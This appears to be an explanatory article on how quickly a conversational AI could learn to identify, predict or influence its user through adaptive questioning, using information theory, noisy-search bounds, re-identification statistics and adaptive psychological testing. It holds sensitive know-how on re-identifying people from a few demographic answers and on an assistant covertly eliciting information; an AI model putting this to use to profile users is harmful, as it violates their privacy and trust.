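# How Fast a Conversational AI Could Learn a Detailed Model of Its User

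## What it means to model a person, and how to measure it

User modelling means building a description of a person from what they say and do, so that a system can predict things about them. Online shops build such descriptions from purchases, and teaching software builds them from test answers. A conversational AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude can also ask the user questions. Choosing each question based on the answers so far is called adaptive questioning. The system's user model is whatever it holds about one user, in written notes or in its internal state. Measuring how fast adaptive questioning could produce a detailed user model requires defining "detailed" and counting what the system has learned in bits, the unit of information used in information theory.

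Suppose a woman asks an assistant which medical check-ups she is due and where she could get them. The assistant asks for her ZIP code (the US postal code), sex and date of birth, and she answers 90210, female and 2 January 1971. Each question has an obvious use, but each answer also narrows down who she could be. According to a primer by the digital-rights group EFF, 90210 had 21,733 residents in 2007. About 6.6 billion people were alive then, so her ZIP code rules out all but one person in 300,000. Her sex leaves about 10,900 people. If birthdays fall evenly across the year, about 30 of those women share hers, and if their ages are spread over about eighty years, her year of birth most likely leaves only her.

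Census data support this. Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* gives the well-known estimate that ZIP code, sex and date of birth probably made 87% of Americans unique in 1990. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, found 61% for the same year and 63.3% for 2000, and could not explain why the 1990 figure was lower than the earlier estimate. Golle also found that using only the year of birth instead of the full date reduced the share of people who were unique from 63.3% to 0.2%. The woman's check-ups depend on her age, so the year would have been enough, without the day and month that made her much easier to identify.

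### Counting in bits

Learning a fact that holds for a share p of the candidates removes −log₂ p bits of uncertainty, or one bit each time the number of candidates is halved. By EFF's figures, knowing that someone lives in ZIP code 90210 provides 18.2 bits, and knowing their birthday without the year provides 8.5. Knowing that the person is a woman adds one more, for a total of 27.7. Identifying one person out of 6.6 billion takes 32.6 bits, so another 4.9 are needed to distinguish her from the other women in that ZIP code who share her birthday, a group of about 30 including her.

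Such sums work only for facts that do not overlap. A star sign gives 3.58 bits to someone who knows nothing else about the person, but no bits to someone who already knows their birthday. For someone who knows only that the birthday is in December, learning that the sign is Capricorn gives 1.63 bits.

Before a question goes out, the system does not know which answer will come back, so it needs an average over the possible answers. That average is the entropy:

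H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here X is the unknown and p(x) is the probability that the system assigns to each possible value. The system's prior is the set of probabilities it starts with before the person's first answer, based on knowledge of the population or other data. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of one bit if both answers are equally likely. If nine people in ten say yes, the entropy is only 0.47 bits, because the system could usually have guessed the answer.

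Mutual information measures how much one quantity tells about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

The last term is the average entropy that remains in X once the system knows Y. For example, suppose X is whether a user would take a sure payment over a gamble, and half of all users would. Y is the user's answer to "Are you careful with money?" If the answer matches the choice 90% of the time, the uncertainty falls from 1 bit to 0.47, so the answer provides 0.53 bits of information about the choice. If it matches 70% of the time, it provides only 0.12 bits. The percentage of correct guesses can therefore make a system look better than it is, because 70% seems much closer to 90% than 0.12 bits is to 0.53.

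### Choosing the next question

The expected information gain of a question is the mutual information between its answer and some target, worked out before anyone asks it. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956 as a way of choosing experiments, as *Optimal experimental design* (2024) recounts. Mutual information is symmetric, so there are two ways to compute the gain. Write θ for the target, q for the question, Y for its answer and E for an average over what the system considers possible:

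EIG(q) = H(θ) − E[H(θ|Y)]

EIG(q) = H(Y) − E[H(Y|θ)]

The upper line is the fall in uncertainty about the target. The lower line is the entropy of the answer minus the entropy it would still have if the system already knew the target.

A small example shows why the lower line is useful. If the target is the user's household type, and four types are equally likely (a person living alone, a couple without children, a couple with children, or a single parent), the system starts with 2 bits of uncertainty.

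| Question | Entropy of the answer | Entropy left in the answer once the household is known | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you have children at home? | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| Do you live alone? | 0.81 bits | 0 | 0.81 bits |
| Is your house number even? | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |

The upper line gives the same results. The answer to "Do you live alone?" is yes one time in four, which identifies the household, and no three times in four, which leaves three possibilities, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 1.19 bits, a fall of 0.81. The house number is as unpredictable as the presence of children but gives the system no information about the household. A system that sought the most unpredictable answers would ask its users useless questions like this.

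After each answer, the system updates its beliefs and recalculates the gains. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) write in their review of the method, *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, that this step-by-step approach is usually more effective than fixing all the questions in advance. They add that the target can be anything, provided the system can simulate it and the answers together. In *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language*, Wang, Zollo and colleagues (2025) target the person's answers to questions nobody has asked yet, instead of trying to specify the person's hidden traits. For example, a survey may have room for 5 questions when the researcher wants to know the answers to 1,000.

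These are all expected gains, which the system calculates from its own model of how people answer. In *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026) warn that a misspecified model, one with wrong assumptions, can lead the system to choose questions that look highly informative but turn out not to be.

A question can also make the system's estimate worse. In the careful-with-money example, we can score the system by log₂ of the probability it gives to the truth. Before asking, it gives 0.5 to each possibility and scores −1. Suppose it assumes that answers match choices nine times in ten, when the real rate is seven in ten. After each answer, it will give 0.9 to the possibility the answer indicates, so its average score will be 0.7 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.3 × log₂ 0.1, or about −1.10. Under its assumed rate, the expected gain was 0.53 bits. Instead, it ends up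 more confident but scores on average 0.10 bits worse than if it had not asked.

### Identifying, predicting and influencing

People use "a detailed model of a person" to mean at least three different abilities, each with its own target θ. Identifying someone means finding out which known individual they are. Predicting someone means correctly guessing their answers to held-out questions, whose answers the system has not seen. For influence, the target is the difference between what the person would do after hearing one message and what they would do after hearing another, or none. We can never observe this difference for a single person, because once they have heard one message, we can't see how they would have acted without it.

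Identifying a person is very different from predicting her opinions. Anyone with a register to look her up in could probably identify the woman in 90210 from her three answers. The day and month of her birth provide much of the identifying information, 8.5 bits, but are almost useless for predicting whether she trusts the courts.

Even demographic facts that sound more relevant do little to improve prediction. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had a language model imitate 1,052 American adults and answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of attitudes. When the model had only demographic facts such as age, sex and race, it matched people's real answers 60.4% of the time. Predicting the sample's most common answer to each question for everyone was right 59.3% of the time.

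Knowing a user's opinions would not be enough to know how to influence her either. With a two-hour interview and survey answers, the simulations of Park and colleagues reached 72.8%. When run through five published experiments, the same simulations overstated the effect of the treatment by a median factor of 4.9. They got the order of the effects largely right, with a correlation of 0.92 between simulated and real sizes, so they were some guide to which treatments work best. But these are average effects on groups, from only five studies, and a system could learn which message works best on average without knowing anything about the individual user.

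Conversely, a system can know a good deal about someone without knowing their name. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes identification as two steps, profiling an anonymous person and then matching the profile to a known one. The researchers gave language-model agents with web search the transcripts of interviews with 33 scientists about their past research. By the researchers' own judgement, the agents named 9 scientists correctly and 2 wrongly, and declined or gave up on the other 22. In another test, the agents named 67% of 338 users of the forum Hacker News. Those users had publicly linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and although the researchers removed the links for the test, they consider such people easier to find than most. Matching depends on what information about a person is available elsewhere online, which a system can't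 change by asking better questions.

### What no further question removes

Asking a person more questions removes only some of the uncertainty about them. Statisticians call the removable part epistemic and the rest aleatoric. Wang and colleagues give the example of a teacher who has seen a student's answers to a very large set of questions. The teacher could probably predict the student's future answers completely, apart from errors due to random variation.

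The same split appears in the lower formula for expected information gain. If the target is everything stable about a person, then the term the formula subtracts, the entropy left in the answer given the target, measures the person's own inconsistency. If someone would say yes on eight days out of ten, each answer carries 0.72 bits of uncertainty, even with a perfect model of everything stable about her.

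Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, write that for at least 75 years researchers have found that about a quarter of respondents change their answer when asked the same question twice. Researchers disagree about whether better questions could lower that share, because unstable answers might come from badly made questions or from people who have no real opinion. *Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics* rejects both explanations and concludes that people's preferences are stable but their responses are prone to error, mostly because of an inherent human trait with roots in things like mind wandering. If that is right, an assistant would still get most of these errors even if its questions were perfectly worded.

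Researchers therefore ask people the same questions twice to get a benchmark for how well anyone could predict them. This benchmark, the retest ceiling, is how well each person's two sets of answers agree. Park and colleagues waited two weeks, short enough that few of the attitudes should have changed. With a gap of years, changes of mind would also count as noise.

Calling the retest figure a "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because the earlier answer is noisy too and a system can do better than it. The woman who says yes on eight days out of ten gives the same answer on two different days only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), yet a system that always predicts yes for her is right 80% of the time. The same is true of scores on a scale. In classical test theory, the correlation between an observed score and the true one is the square root of the test's reliability, and *Non-identifiability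 of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) uses this rule to set a ceiling for models of human ratings. If two sittings of a test correlate at 0.81, a perfect prediction of the stable score would correlate at 0.9 with either sitting.

A system can also score well without knowing anything about the individual. If 90% of people say yes to a question, a system that answers yes for everybody is 90% accurate but has learned zero bits about anyone. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) therefore subtracts the average answer to each question and measures how well a system predicts each person's deviation from it. The paper then splits the deviation into noise and a stable part, which repeated answers share. The stable part is the most that any predictor could explain. As a check, the paper shuffles a system's predictions for a question among the people who answered it.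 Shuffling doesn't change the average or spread of the predictions, so any score that remains does not come from knowledge of individuals.

### From correlations to bits

Psychologists usually report how well they have measured a trait as a correlation r between the inferred score and the true one, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect match. If both scores follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve, extended to pairs), r converts directly into mutual information:

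I = −½ log₂(1 − r²)

The formula follows from the entropy of a normal distribution with variance σ², which is ½ log₂(2πeσ²). Once the system has the inferred score, the variance of the true score shrinks from σ² to (1 − r²)σ². Subtracting the new entropy from the old cancels everything but the factor 1 − r².

For r = 0.9, 1 − r² is 0.19, its base-2 logarithm is about −2.4, and the result is 1.2 bits. This means the band of plausible scores is 44% as wide as it was before. A correlation of 0.5 gives only 0.21 bits, and one of 0.99 gives 2.8, so going from 0.9 to 0.99 takes more information than going from 0 to 0.9.

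The conversion from correlation to bits can be wrong for two reasons. First, nobody observes true scores, so in practice r compares the inference with another imperfect test. An observed correlation of 0.81 converts to 0.77 bits, but if the comparison test has a reliability of 0.81, the correlation with the true score is 0.9 and the system has 1.2 bits. Second, the formula assumes normal distributions. It fails for a yes-or-no attribute, because a perfect correlation would give infinitely many bits about something that holds at most one.

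Where the assumption is reasonable, the amounts of information are small. Estimates of ten unrelated traits, each correlating 0.9 with the true value, provide about 12 bits in total, while picking one person out of the world's population takes 32.6 bits. A yes-or-no answer can carry at most one bit.

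## Theory: the fewest questions that could be enough

Because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, a system that has to learn 33 bits needs at least 33 answers. Counting gives the same limit without using probabilities. Suppose a system asks T yes-or-no questions and then names a person. Each question can depend on the earlier answers, but the full sequence of answers determines the name. There are 2ᵀ possible sequences, so the system can name at most 2ᵀ different people.

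About 8.3 billion people are alive today. Singling out any one of them takes 33 yes-or-no questions, because 2³² is about 4.3 billion and 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. If everyone is equally likely at the start, a system that stops after 32 questions names the right person at most 52% of the time, and one that stops after 20 does so at most once in about 7,900 attempts.

This lower bound holds for every system because the argument does not depend on how the system picks its questions. More intelligence would lower the bound only if it let the system start with fewer candidates or get more than one bit from an answer.

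To show that a speed is attainable, someone has to describe a strategy that reaches it. For example, a system could identify its user in 33 questions if everyone alive were assigned a binary number and the system asked for the digits of the user's number one at a time. This strategy wouldn't work in practice, because people wouldn't know their numbers. Most of the attainable speeds in this theory depend on similar assumptions about which questions the system can ask and how people answer them.

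The same count limits prediction. Five yes-or-no answers sort people into at most 32 groups, and a system that knows nothing else about them has to make the same predictions for everyone in a group. Still, one answer can improve many predictions. If a thousand opinions all follow party loyalty, an answer about party helps predict all of them.

### Starting with some knowledge

Candidates are rarely equally likely. Suppose an assistant on a family's tablet needs to know who is typing. Going by past use, it is the mother half the time, the father a quarter of the time, and each of two children an eighth of the time. The entropy is 1.75 bits. If the assistant asks "Are you the mother?", then "Are you the father?", then "Are you the older child?", stopping as soon as it knows, it needs 1.75 questions on average. If it instead split the family into two pairs, asked which pair the person was in,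 and then asked which member of that pair they were, it would always need two questions.

No strategy using yes-or-no questions can average fewer questions than the entropy. Huffman coding, a method from data compression, finds the best strategy by working backwards. It joins the two least likely candidates into a group, treats them as one candidate with their combined probability, and repeats this until everyone is in one group. The system then asks its questions in the reverse order, each time finding out which of the two joined candidates or groups includes the person. The average is always less than one question above the entropy. This assumes the system can ask about any group. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, note that a system limited to comparisons in an ordered list, such as "Does your name come before M?", can average two questions above the entropy.

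A wrong prior makes the search slower. Suppose the family's habits change, so that the younger child now uses the tablet half the time, the older child a quarter, and each parent an eighth. With the old order of questions, identifying the user would now take 2.6 questions on average, more than if we ignored the family's habits.

Side information, S, is whatever the system knows before it asks anything. It lowers the starting entropy on average from H(X) to H(X|S). A network address that places the user in a town of 20,000 people leaves 14.3 bits, so 15 questions could be enough. A payment record with the user's name on it may leave none.

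### Wrong answers

In 1961 the mathematician Alfréd Rényi described a version of Twenty Questions in which some answers are wrong. Stanisław Ulam later came up with a similar puzzle, now called the Rényi–Ulam game. One player thinks of one of a million objects and may lie once, and the problem is to find how many questions the other player needs to identify the object.

Without lies, 20 yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of a million objects. If one answer may be a lie, each object fits T + 1 sequences of answers to T questions: the truthful one, and one for each place where the lie could be. Two objects can't share a sequence, or the questioner could not tell them apart. So a million objects need (T + 1) million of the 2ᵀ possible sequences. With 24 questions there are too few sequences, and with 25 there are enough.

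A simple strategy needs only 25 questions. The questioner numbers the objects, asks for the 20 binary digits of the chosen object's number, and adds five check questions, each asking whether a certain set of those digits contains an odd number of ones. The five checks have 32 possible outcomes, enough to identify which of the 25 answers was a lie, or to show that none was. The same calculation for 8.3 billion people gives 39 questions, instead of the 33 needed when every answer is true.

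People do not stick to a fixed number of errors, so a more realistic model makes each answer wrong with probability e, independently of the others. The term that the formula for expected information gain subtracts is then:

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

An answer therefore provides at most 1 − h(e) bits.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Most bits per answer | Answers needed for 33 bits |
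|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 33 |
| 10% | 0.53 | about 62 |
| 20% | 0.28 | about 119 |
| 30% | 0.12 | about 278 |
| 40% | 0.03 | about 1,140 |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |

Past 50%, the answers become useful again. Someone who always lies is as informative as someone who always tells the truth, if the system knows they always lie.

A system can get close to these numbers if it never rules anybody out. It gives every candidate a weight equal to the probability that they are the right person, and asks questions that each split the total weight in half. If 10% of answers are wrong, it multiplies the weight of everyone who fits an answer by 1.8 and the weight of everyone else by 0.2. The right person's weight rises by a factor of 1.8, or 0.85 bits, nine times out of ten, and otherwise falls by a factor of five, or 2.32 bits. The average rise is 0.53 bits per answer, which equals 1 − h(e), so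 a weight that starts at one in 8.3 billion approaches 1 after about 62 answers.

*Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) treats the same search as a communication problem, in which the target's position is a message and each question is one use of a noisy line. Limits on what such a line can carry therefore also apply to questioning. For searches in an ordered list of n items, *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) uses one of Shannon's theorems to prove that any algorithm must sometimes ask roughly (log₂ n)/C questions, where C is the line's capacity.

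How sure the system wants to be also matters. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, allow a probability δ that the search ends in the wrong place. They prove that the average number of questions that is both necessary and sufficient in an ordered list is, up to a factor that approaches 1 as the list grows:

(1 − δ) log₂ n / (1 − h(e)) + 2 log₂(1/δ) / [(1 − 2e) log₂((1 − e)/e)]

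The second term is roughly the number of questions needed to check the final candidate against its two neighbours in the list. For 8.3 billion people and 10% errors, the formula gives about 67 questions for 99% certainty and only about 70 for 99.9%. A good prior saves more questions than accepting less certainty does. Dereniowski and colleagues show that when the system knows how likely each candidate is, the entropy replaces log₂ n in the main term. In the town of 20,000, that term falls from 62 questions to 27.

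Survey answers are probably noisier than in the 10% example. Jenke and King's figure of a quarter of respondents changing their answer would mean that 14.6% of answers are wrong, if the question is yes-or-no and errors are independent (2 × 0.146 × 0.854 ≈ 0.25). Each answer then provides at most 0.40 bits, so 33 bits take about 83 answers. People make far fewer mistakes about their own date of birth, so this noise slows down predicting opinions more than identifying people.

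### Errors that come back

Weighting the candidates handles errors with fewer questions than asking each question several times and taking the majority answer. If 10% of answers are wrong, weighting takes about 67 questions. Repetition takes 363, because each of the 33 questions must be asked 11 times to be 99% sure that every majority is right. Nowak (2009), in *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search*, finds that repetition multiplies the number of questions by a factor that keeps growing with the length of the list, and conjectures that this is unavoidable.

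Repeating a question also helps only if each answer has an independent chance of being wrong, as Nowak's model assumes. A woman who wrongly believes she is careful with money will say she is careful every time she is asked, so her answers after the first provide no information. If one person in ten is persistently wrong about this, and the two possibilities were equally likely at the start, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain however often the system asks. Gu and Xu mention a similar problem in sorting. If an algorithm can compare each pair of items only once, it can't average out errors, and no method can reliably put the whole list in the right order.

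When repeating a question doesn't help, asking different ones can. The system could ask the woman whether she was overdrawn last month, or what she did with her last bonus. If the errors in these answers are independent, each answer again provides up to 1 − h(e) bits. But if she wants to look careful with money, she may skew all her answers in the same direction, and a system that treats the errors as independent will become confident in a false picture of her.

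Whether this counts as an error depends on what the system is predicting. Her answer is misleading as evidence of how she will spend her money, but it is the right evidence for predicting how she will answer a held-out question about whether she is careful, because she will probably say yes again.

### When the system can't ask about any group it likes

The best figures so far all depend on the system having a question that splits the candidates evenly. A thief who could ask the owner of a four-digit PIN questions such as whether the first digit is 5 or more could always find the PIN among the 10,000 possibilities with at most 14 answers. At a cash machine, the thief can only test one PIN at a time, so the first guess provides about 0.0015 bits on average, and it may take 9,999 guesses to be sure of the PIN.

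Nowak gives the general version of this example. If each question can check only one of N candidates, no procedure can do better than going through them one by one, so the number of questions grows in proportion to N. If each question can instead split the remaining candidates in half, log₂ N questions are enough, even though the candidates and the starting entropy are the same.

The available questions also determine whether adaptivity helps. Suppose there are 128 candidates with different dates of birth, in a list ordered by age.

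| What the system can ask about | Most questions needed, choosing as it goes | Most questions needed, all fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Any group of candidates | 7 | 7 |
| Whether the person was born before a chosen date | 7 | 127 |
| One candidate at a time | 127 | 127 |

If the system can ask about any group, adapting its questions to earlier answers saves nothing, because it can write seven questions in advance, one for each binary digit of the person's place on the list. If it can ask only whether the person was born before a given date, an adaptive system can halve the list with each question, but a fixed questionnaire needs a date between every two neighbours on the list, because two people with no date between them would give identical answers. If it can ask about only one candidate at a time, adapting can't shorten the longest search, because each "no" rules out only one candidate.

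Wrong answers do little to change this. *Resolution Limits of Non-Adaptive 20 Questions Search for Multiple Targets* (2021) shows that questions fixed in advance can also reach 1 − h(e) bits per answer, provided the system can ask about any group and the error rate is the same for every question. An adaptive system can still save some questions by stopping early when the answers happen to be clear.

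Ordinary conversation is probably closest to the middle row of the table. A system can ask about age, work, family and opinions, but not about arbitrary groups, and the most useful next question depends on the answers so far. For example, "Which ward do you work on?" is a useful question for a nurse but for almost no one else.

### Choosing one question at a time

A system that can ask only a limited number of questions has to choose which to ask first. Planning the whole tree of questions and follow-ups is usually impractical. Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved that finding the best tree is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. Systems therefore use greedy selection, choosing the question that looks best at each step.

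When yes-or-no answers contain no errors, greedy selection is called generalised binary search. At each step, the system asks the question that splits the remaining candidates most evenly, then discards those who do not fit the answer. If some candidates are more likely than others, it splits the total probability as evenly as possible instead of the number of people. This maximises the expected information gain, which equals the answer's entropy when there are no errors.

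Nowak gives two conditions under which generalised binary search works nearly as well as possible. The first is that the system can get from any question to any other in small steps, each of which changes only one candidate's answer. If nearly all candidates would say yes to one question and nearly all would say no to another, then some question between them must split the candidates about evenly. The second is that there is a mix of questions to which each candidate would say yes half the time. Under both conditions, the search needs at most about 1.71 log₂ N questions, or 57 for 8.3 billion people, compared with a minimum of 33.

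Nowak verifies these conditions for problems in geometry, such as finding the plane that separates two sets of points. For questions about people, the conditions would have to hold for the real candidates and for the questions people can answer. A fluent system can change a question's wording slightly, but people's answers won't necessarily change in equally small steps.

Without such structure, the guarantees are much weaker. In *Adaptive Submodularity*, Golovin and Krause (2010) study problems in which the expected benefit of a question never rises as more answers come in. They prove that greedy selection then achieves at least 63% of the benefit of the best possible strategy with the same number of questions. When they analyze identification, they measure benefit as the share of probability that the system has ruled out. Even if the best strategy rules out nearly all of the probability,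 greedy selection is guaranteed to rule out only about 63% of it, which amounts to 1.4 of the 33 bits.

The guarantee also weakens if the prior is wrong. If the system's prior probabilities can be too high or too low by a factor of two, Golovin and Krause's results guarantee only 22% of the best possible benefit.

Golovin and Krause also proved that the average number of questions greedy selection needs to finish is at most (ln(1/p) + 1)² times the best possible average, where p is the prior probability of the least likely candidate. They originally claimed a bound without the square, but Feng Nan and Venkatesh Saligrama found a flaw in the proof in 2017. In the corrected paper, Golovin and Krause left open whether the stronger bound holds for the general class of problems they study. They point out that S. Rao Kosaraju and colleagues (1999) and Sanjoy Dasgupta (2004) had already proved a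 bound that grows only with ln(1/p) for identifying one candidate from error-free yes-or-no answers.

For 8.3 billion equally likely people, the corrected formula allows greedy selection to take up to 568 times as many questions as the best strategy. Without the square, the factor would be about 24. Both factors are worst cases over every possible set of questions, so we can't infer from them how greedy selection performs with real people.

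Greedy selection can do badly when questions are informative only in combination. Suppose the target is whether a woman votes for the same party as her partner, and each is equally likely to vote for either of two parties, independently of the other. Asking how she votes or how her partner votes provides no information about the target on its own, but the two answers together determine it. A greedy system would pass over both questions in favour of any third question that provides even a hundredth of a bit. The example violates Golovin and Krause's condition because the benefit of the second question rises from zero to one bit once the system has the answer to the first.

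Sometimes, though, planning ahead gains nothing. Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017), in *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, study a system that learns someone's tastes by asking which of several options they like best. They describe each option by its features and assume that the person gives each feature a weight. They also assume that the chances of error depend only on which option the person truly prefers and stay the same from question to question.

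Under these assumptions, an answer provides exactly as many bits about the person's tastes as about which option she truly prefers. No answer can provide more than a fixed maximum, whatever the system has asked before. If the system can invent options freely, it can always find a question that reaches the maximum or comes within a constant factor of it, depending on the kind of errors people make. When greedy selection gets the maximum from every question, no other plan can get more information from the same number of questions.

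A chatbot could invent options, such as a quiet flat 40 minutes from work and a noisy one ten minutes away. The assumption about errors is harder to defend. People choose less consistently when two options appeal to them about equally, so their errors depend on how strongly they prefer one option as well as on which one they prefer.

A more basic danger is that none of the system's candidates is right, which is one form of a misspecified model. Nowak warns that the search may then choose unsuitable questions and finish with a wrong answer. To protect against this, Nowak suggests dividing the questions into thirds. The system chooses the first third adaptively and the second at random, and builds a separate model from each. It spends the last third on questions where the two models disagree, then keeps the model that makes fewer mistakes. On average, the chosen model's error rate is at most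 √(3/n) above that of the better model, where n is the total number of questions. With 300 questions, that is 10 percentage points. The guarantee is fairly loose for so many questions, but it holds even when the right candidate isn't on the list.

### Open-ended answers and the speed of speech

A system can also ask questions with more than two possible answers. A question with k equally likely answers can provide log₂ k bits, so asking for someone's month of birth provides up to 3.6. "What are your full name and address?" could provide all 33 bits at once, although a system trying to hide what it wants to know could not ask this. The counting bound still applies to open-ended questions, but a paragraph of text has so many possible versions that the bound hardly limits anything. How fast people can speak or type is then a more useful limit.

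*Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a study of 17 languages from France's CNRS, estimates that each syllable carries 5 to 8 bits, depending on the language. Multiplying this by the number of syllables spoken per second gives about 39 bits per second for all 17.

Zheng and Meister (2024) arrive at lower figures for English in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They assume that English text carries only about one bit per character, because readers can guess much of what comes next. Narration at 160 words per minute then carries 13 bits per second, and a skilled typist at 120 words per minute produces 10. In their Twenty Questions example, if a good guesser usually wins, the other player must be choosing from about a million things in a few seconds, which is 20 bits in that time.

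Zheng and Meister conclude that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. Their estimates for individual activities range from about 5 for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects, so the figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate, far from a proven limit. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* notes that the figure averages very different activities and has drawn objections. But even at 10 bits per second, a person could type 33 bits in 3.3 seconds and 36,000 bits in an hour.

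The system might also learn from information that these estimates leave out. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the 10-bit figure counts only differences that change the outcome of the task. Pressing a key slightly harder doesn't change the text, so it isn't counted. But a system modeling the typist could learn from typing rhythm or the length of a pause. The rate at which people produce text therefore doesn't limit how much they reveal about themselves.

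However, most of the bits in the text have nothing to do with the target. Suppose a user describes her weekend in 100 words. At five characters per word and one bit per character, that is about 500 bits. If the target is whether she trusts the courts, at most one of those bits can be about it, and the real figure is probably much lower. Knowing her view of the courts would barely help a system predict which words she would use to describe a late train and a wet picnic.

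The same description could reveal a lot about her identity. If she names her village and says she teaches at its school, only a handful of people may fit.

A detailed model of someone's traits requires little information. Good estimates of ten unrelated traits contain 12 bits, or 1/3,000 of the information in an hour of typing. A person can type or say that much in seconds. In practice, learning a trait takes longer because each answer depends only weakly on the trait, and because halving the error takes about four times as many answers.

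## Adaptive tests: how many questions a psychological trait takes

Schools, clinics and employers already measure people's abilities and traits with adaptive questioning, which psychologists call computerised adaptive testing. It provides good evidence on how many answers it takes to measure a trait, because researchers can compare a short adaptive test with the full set of questions it draws on.

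*Development of a Computerized Adaptive Test for Depression* (Gibbons, Weiss and colleagues, 2012) reports two patients' tests answer by answer. Both patients first rated how often they had felt depressed in the past two weeks. The first answered "a little of the time", and the program next asked about low spirits. The second answered "most of the time", and the program next asked whether life had seemed not worth living. The test ended after 11 questions for the first patient, whose score corresponded to a 33% chance of meeting the criteria for major depression, and after 12 for the second, whose score corresponded to a 99% chance.

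### How the test chooses its questions

An adaptive test needs a bank of calibrated items. An item is a question, or a statement to agree or disagree with. To calibrate it, researchers give it to many people and work out how their answers depend on the trait. Item response theory describes this dependence as a curve. For yes-or-no items, the two-parameter logistic model gives the probability of a yes as:

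P(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's level of the trait, on a scale where the population has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The item's difficulty, b, is the level at which a person is equally likely to say yes or no. Its discrimination, a, is how steeply the probability of a yes rises with θ around that level. If an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, someone at level 0 has a 12% chance of saying yes, someone at level 1 has a 50% chance, and someone at level 2 has an 88% chance.

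To choose the next item, the test estimates the person's level from the answers so far and looks for the item with the most Fisher information at that level. Fisher information measures how well an answer distinguishes the person from people with slightly different levels:

I(θ) = a² P(θ) (1 − P(θ))

An item with discrimination a provides the most information, a²/4, when its difficulty equals the person's level. For an item with a discrimination of 2, that maximum is 1 unit. The same item provides 0.42 units for someone one standard deviation away from its difficulty, and only 0.07 for someone two away. A severely depressed patient would almost certainly say yes to a question about mild symptoms, so the answer would add little.

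This is close to greedy selection, but Fisher information is easier to compute than expected information gain. However, it depends on a single best estimate of the person's level, which may be far off after only a few answers.

After each answer, the test reweights the possible trait levels, as a search with some wrong answers reweights its candidates. The standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimate) is about one over the square root of the total information from the items answered. The test by Gibbons and colleagues stops when the standard error reaches 0.3, or earlier if no remaining item is informative enough.

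### Why precision comes slowly

Suppose every item has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty that matches the person exactly. Each answer adds 1 unit of information, so n answers on their own give a standard error of 1/√n. A standard normal prior adds one more unit, because its variance is 1. The remaining error is therefore about 1/√(1 + n), and since it started at 1, the system has learned about ½ log₂(1 + n) bits.

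| Questions | Remaining error | Bits learned about the trait | Bits from bisection without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.7 | 10 |
| 15 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 15 |
| 63 | 0.125 | 3.0 | 63 |

Reducing the error from 0.5 to 0.25 takes 12 more questions, and halving it again takes another 48, whereas bisection would need only one question for each halving.

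The formula overestimates how much the first few questions reveal, because the test has few or no answers to use in matching items to the person. An opening item aimed at the average person provides about 0.33 bits, not 0.5.

The assumption that people answer less predictably as questions get closer to their own level explains why adaptive tests are so much slower than bisection. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) notes that, in a simpler logistic model, the probability of a yes is 0.5 when an item matches the person exactly. For example, someone only slightly more anxious than average might say either yes or no when asked if they are more anxious than most people, whereas a person born in January 1980 can say whether they were born before 1980 as reliably as anyone else. Wrong answers alone would not slow the tests as much. If 10% of answers were wrong wherever the question fell,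 ten answers could still provide 5.3 bits.

Small differences between people are therefore hard to detect. With a discrimination of 2, a person whose trait level matches an item's difficulty says yes 50% of the time, and someone a tenth of a standard deviation higher says yes 55% of the time. Telling them apart takes on the order of a hundred answers. Doubling the discrimination to 4 would cut that number to a quarter. If discrimination could rise without limit, the test would become bisection, with each answer halving the range of possible trait levels.

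Real items are about as informative as those in the example. For the less depressed of the two patients, Gibbons and colleagues report standard errors of 0.62 after one answer, 0.43 after four, 0.34 after eight and 0.30 after eleven. The formula gives 0.71, 0.45, 0.33 and 0.29. The reported errors come from the test's own model, so the match doesn't prove that the patient's answers followed the model.

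*Reducing patient burden of PROMs in healthcare through advanced computerized adaptive testing* (Luijten, Schalet and colleagues, 2025) analysed adaptive tests taken by about 3,300 young people in the Netherlands. Anxiety items provided an average of 0.88 units of information each, and depression items 1.27, including a small contribution from the prior. These items had the advantage of five possible answers instead of two.

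### What the trials found

The adaptive depression test by Gibbons and colleagues used an average of 12.31 of its 389 items, with a range of 7 to 22, and its scores correlated at 0.95 with scores from the full bank. When the researchers allowed a standard error of 0.4 instead of 0.3, the average fell to 5.94 items and the correlation only to 0.92. The adaptive version took a median of 2.29 minutes, compared with 51.66 minutes for all 389 items.

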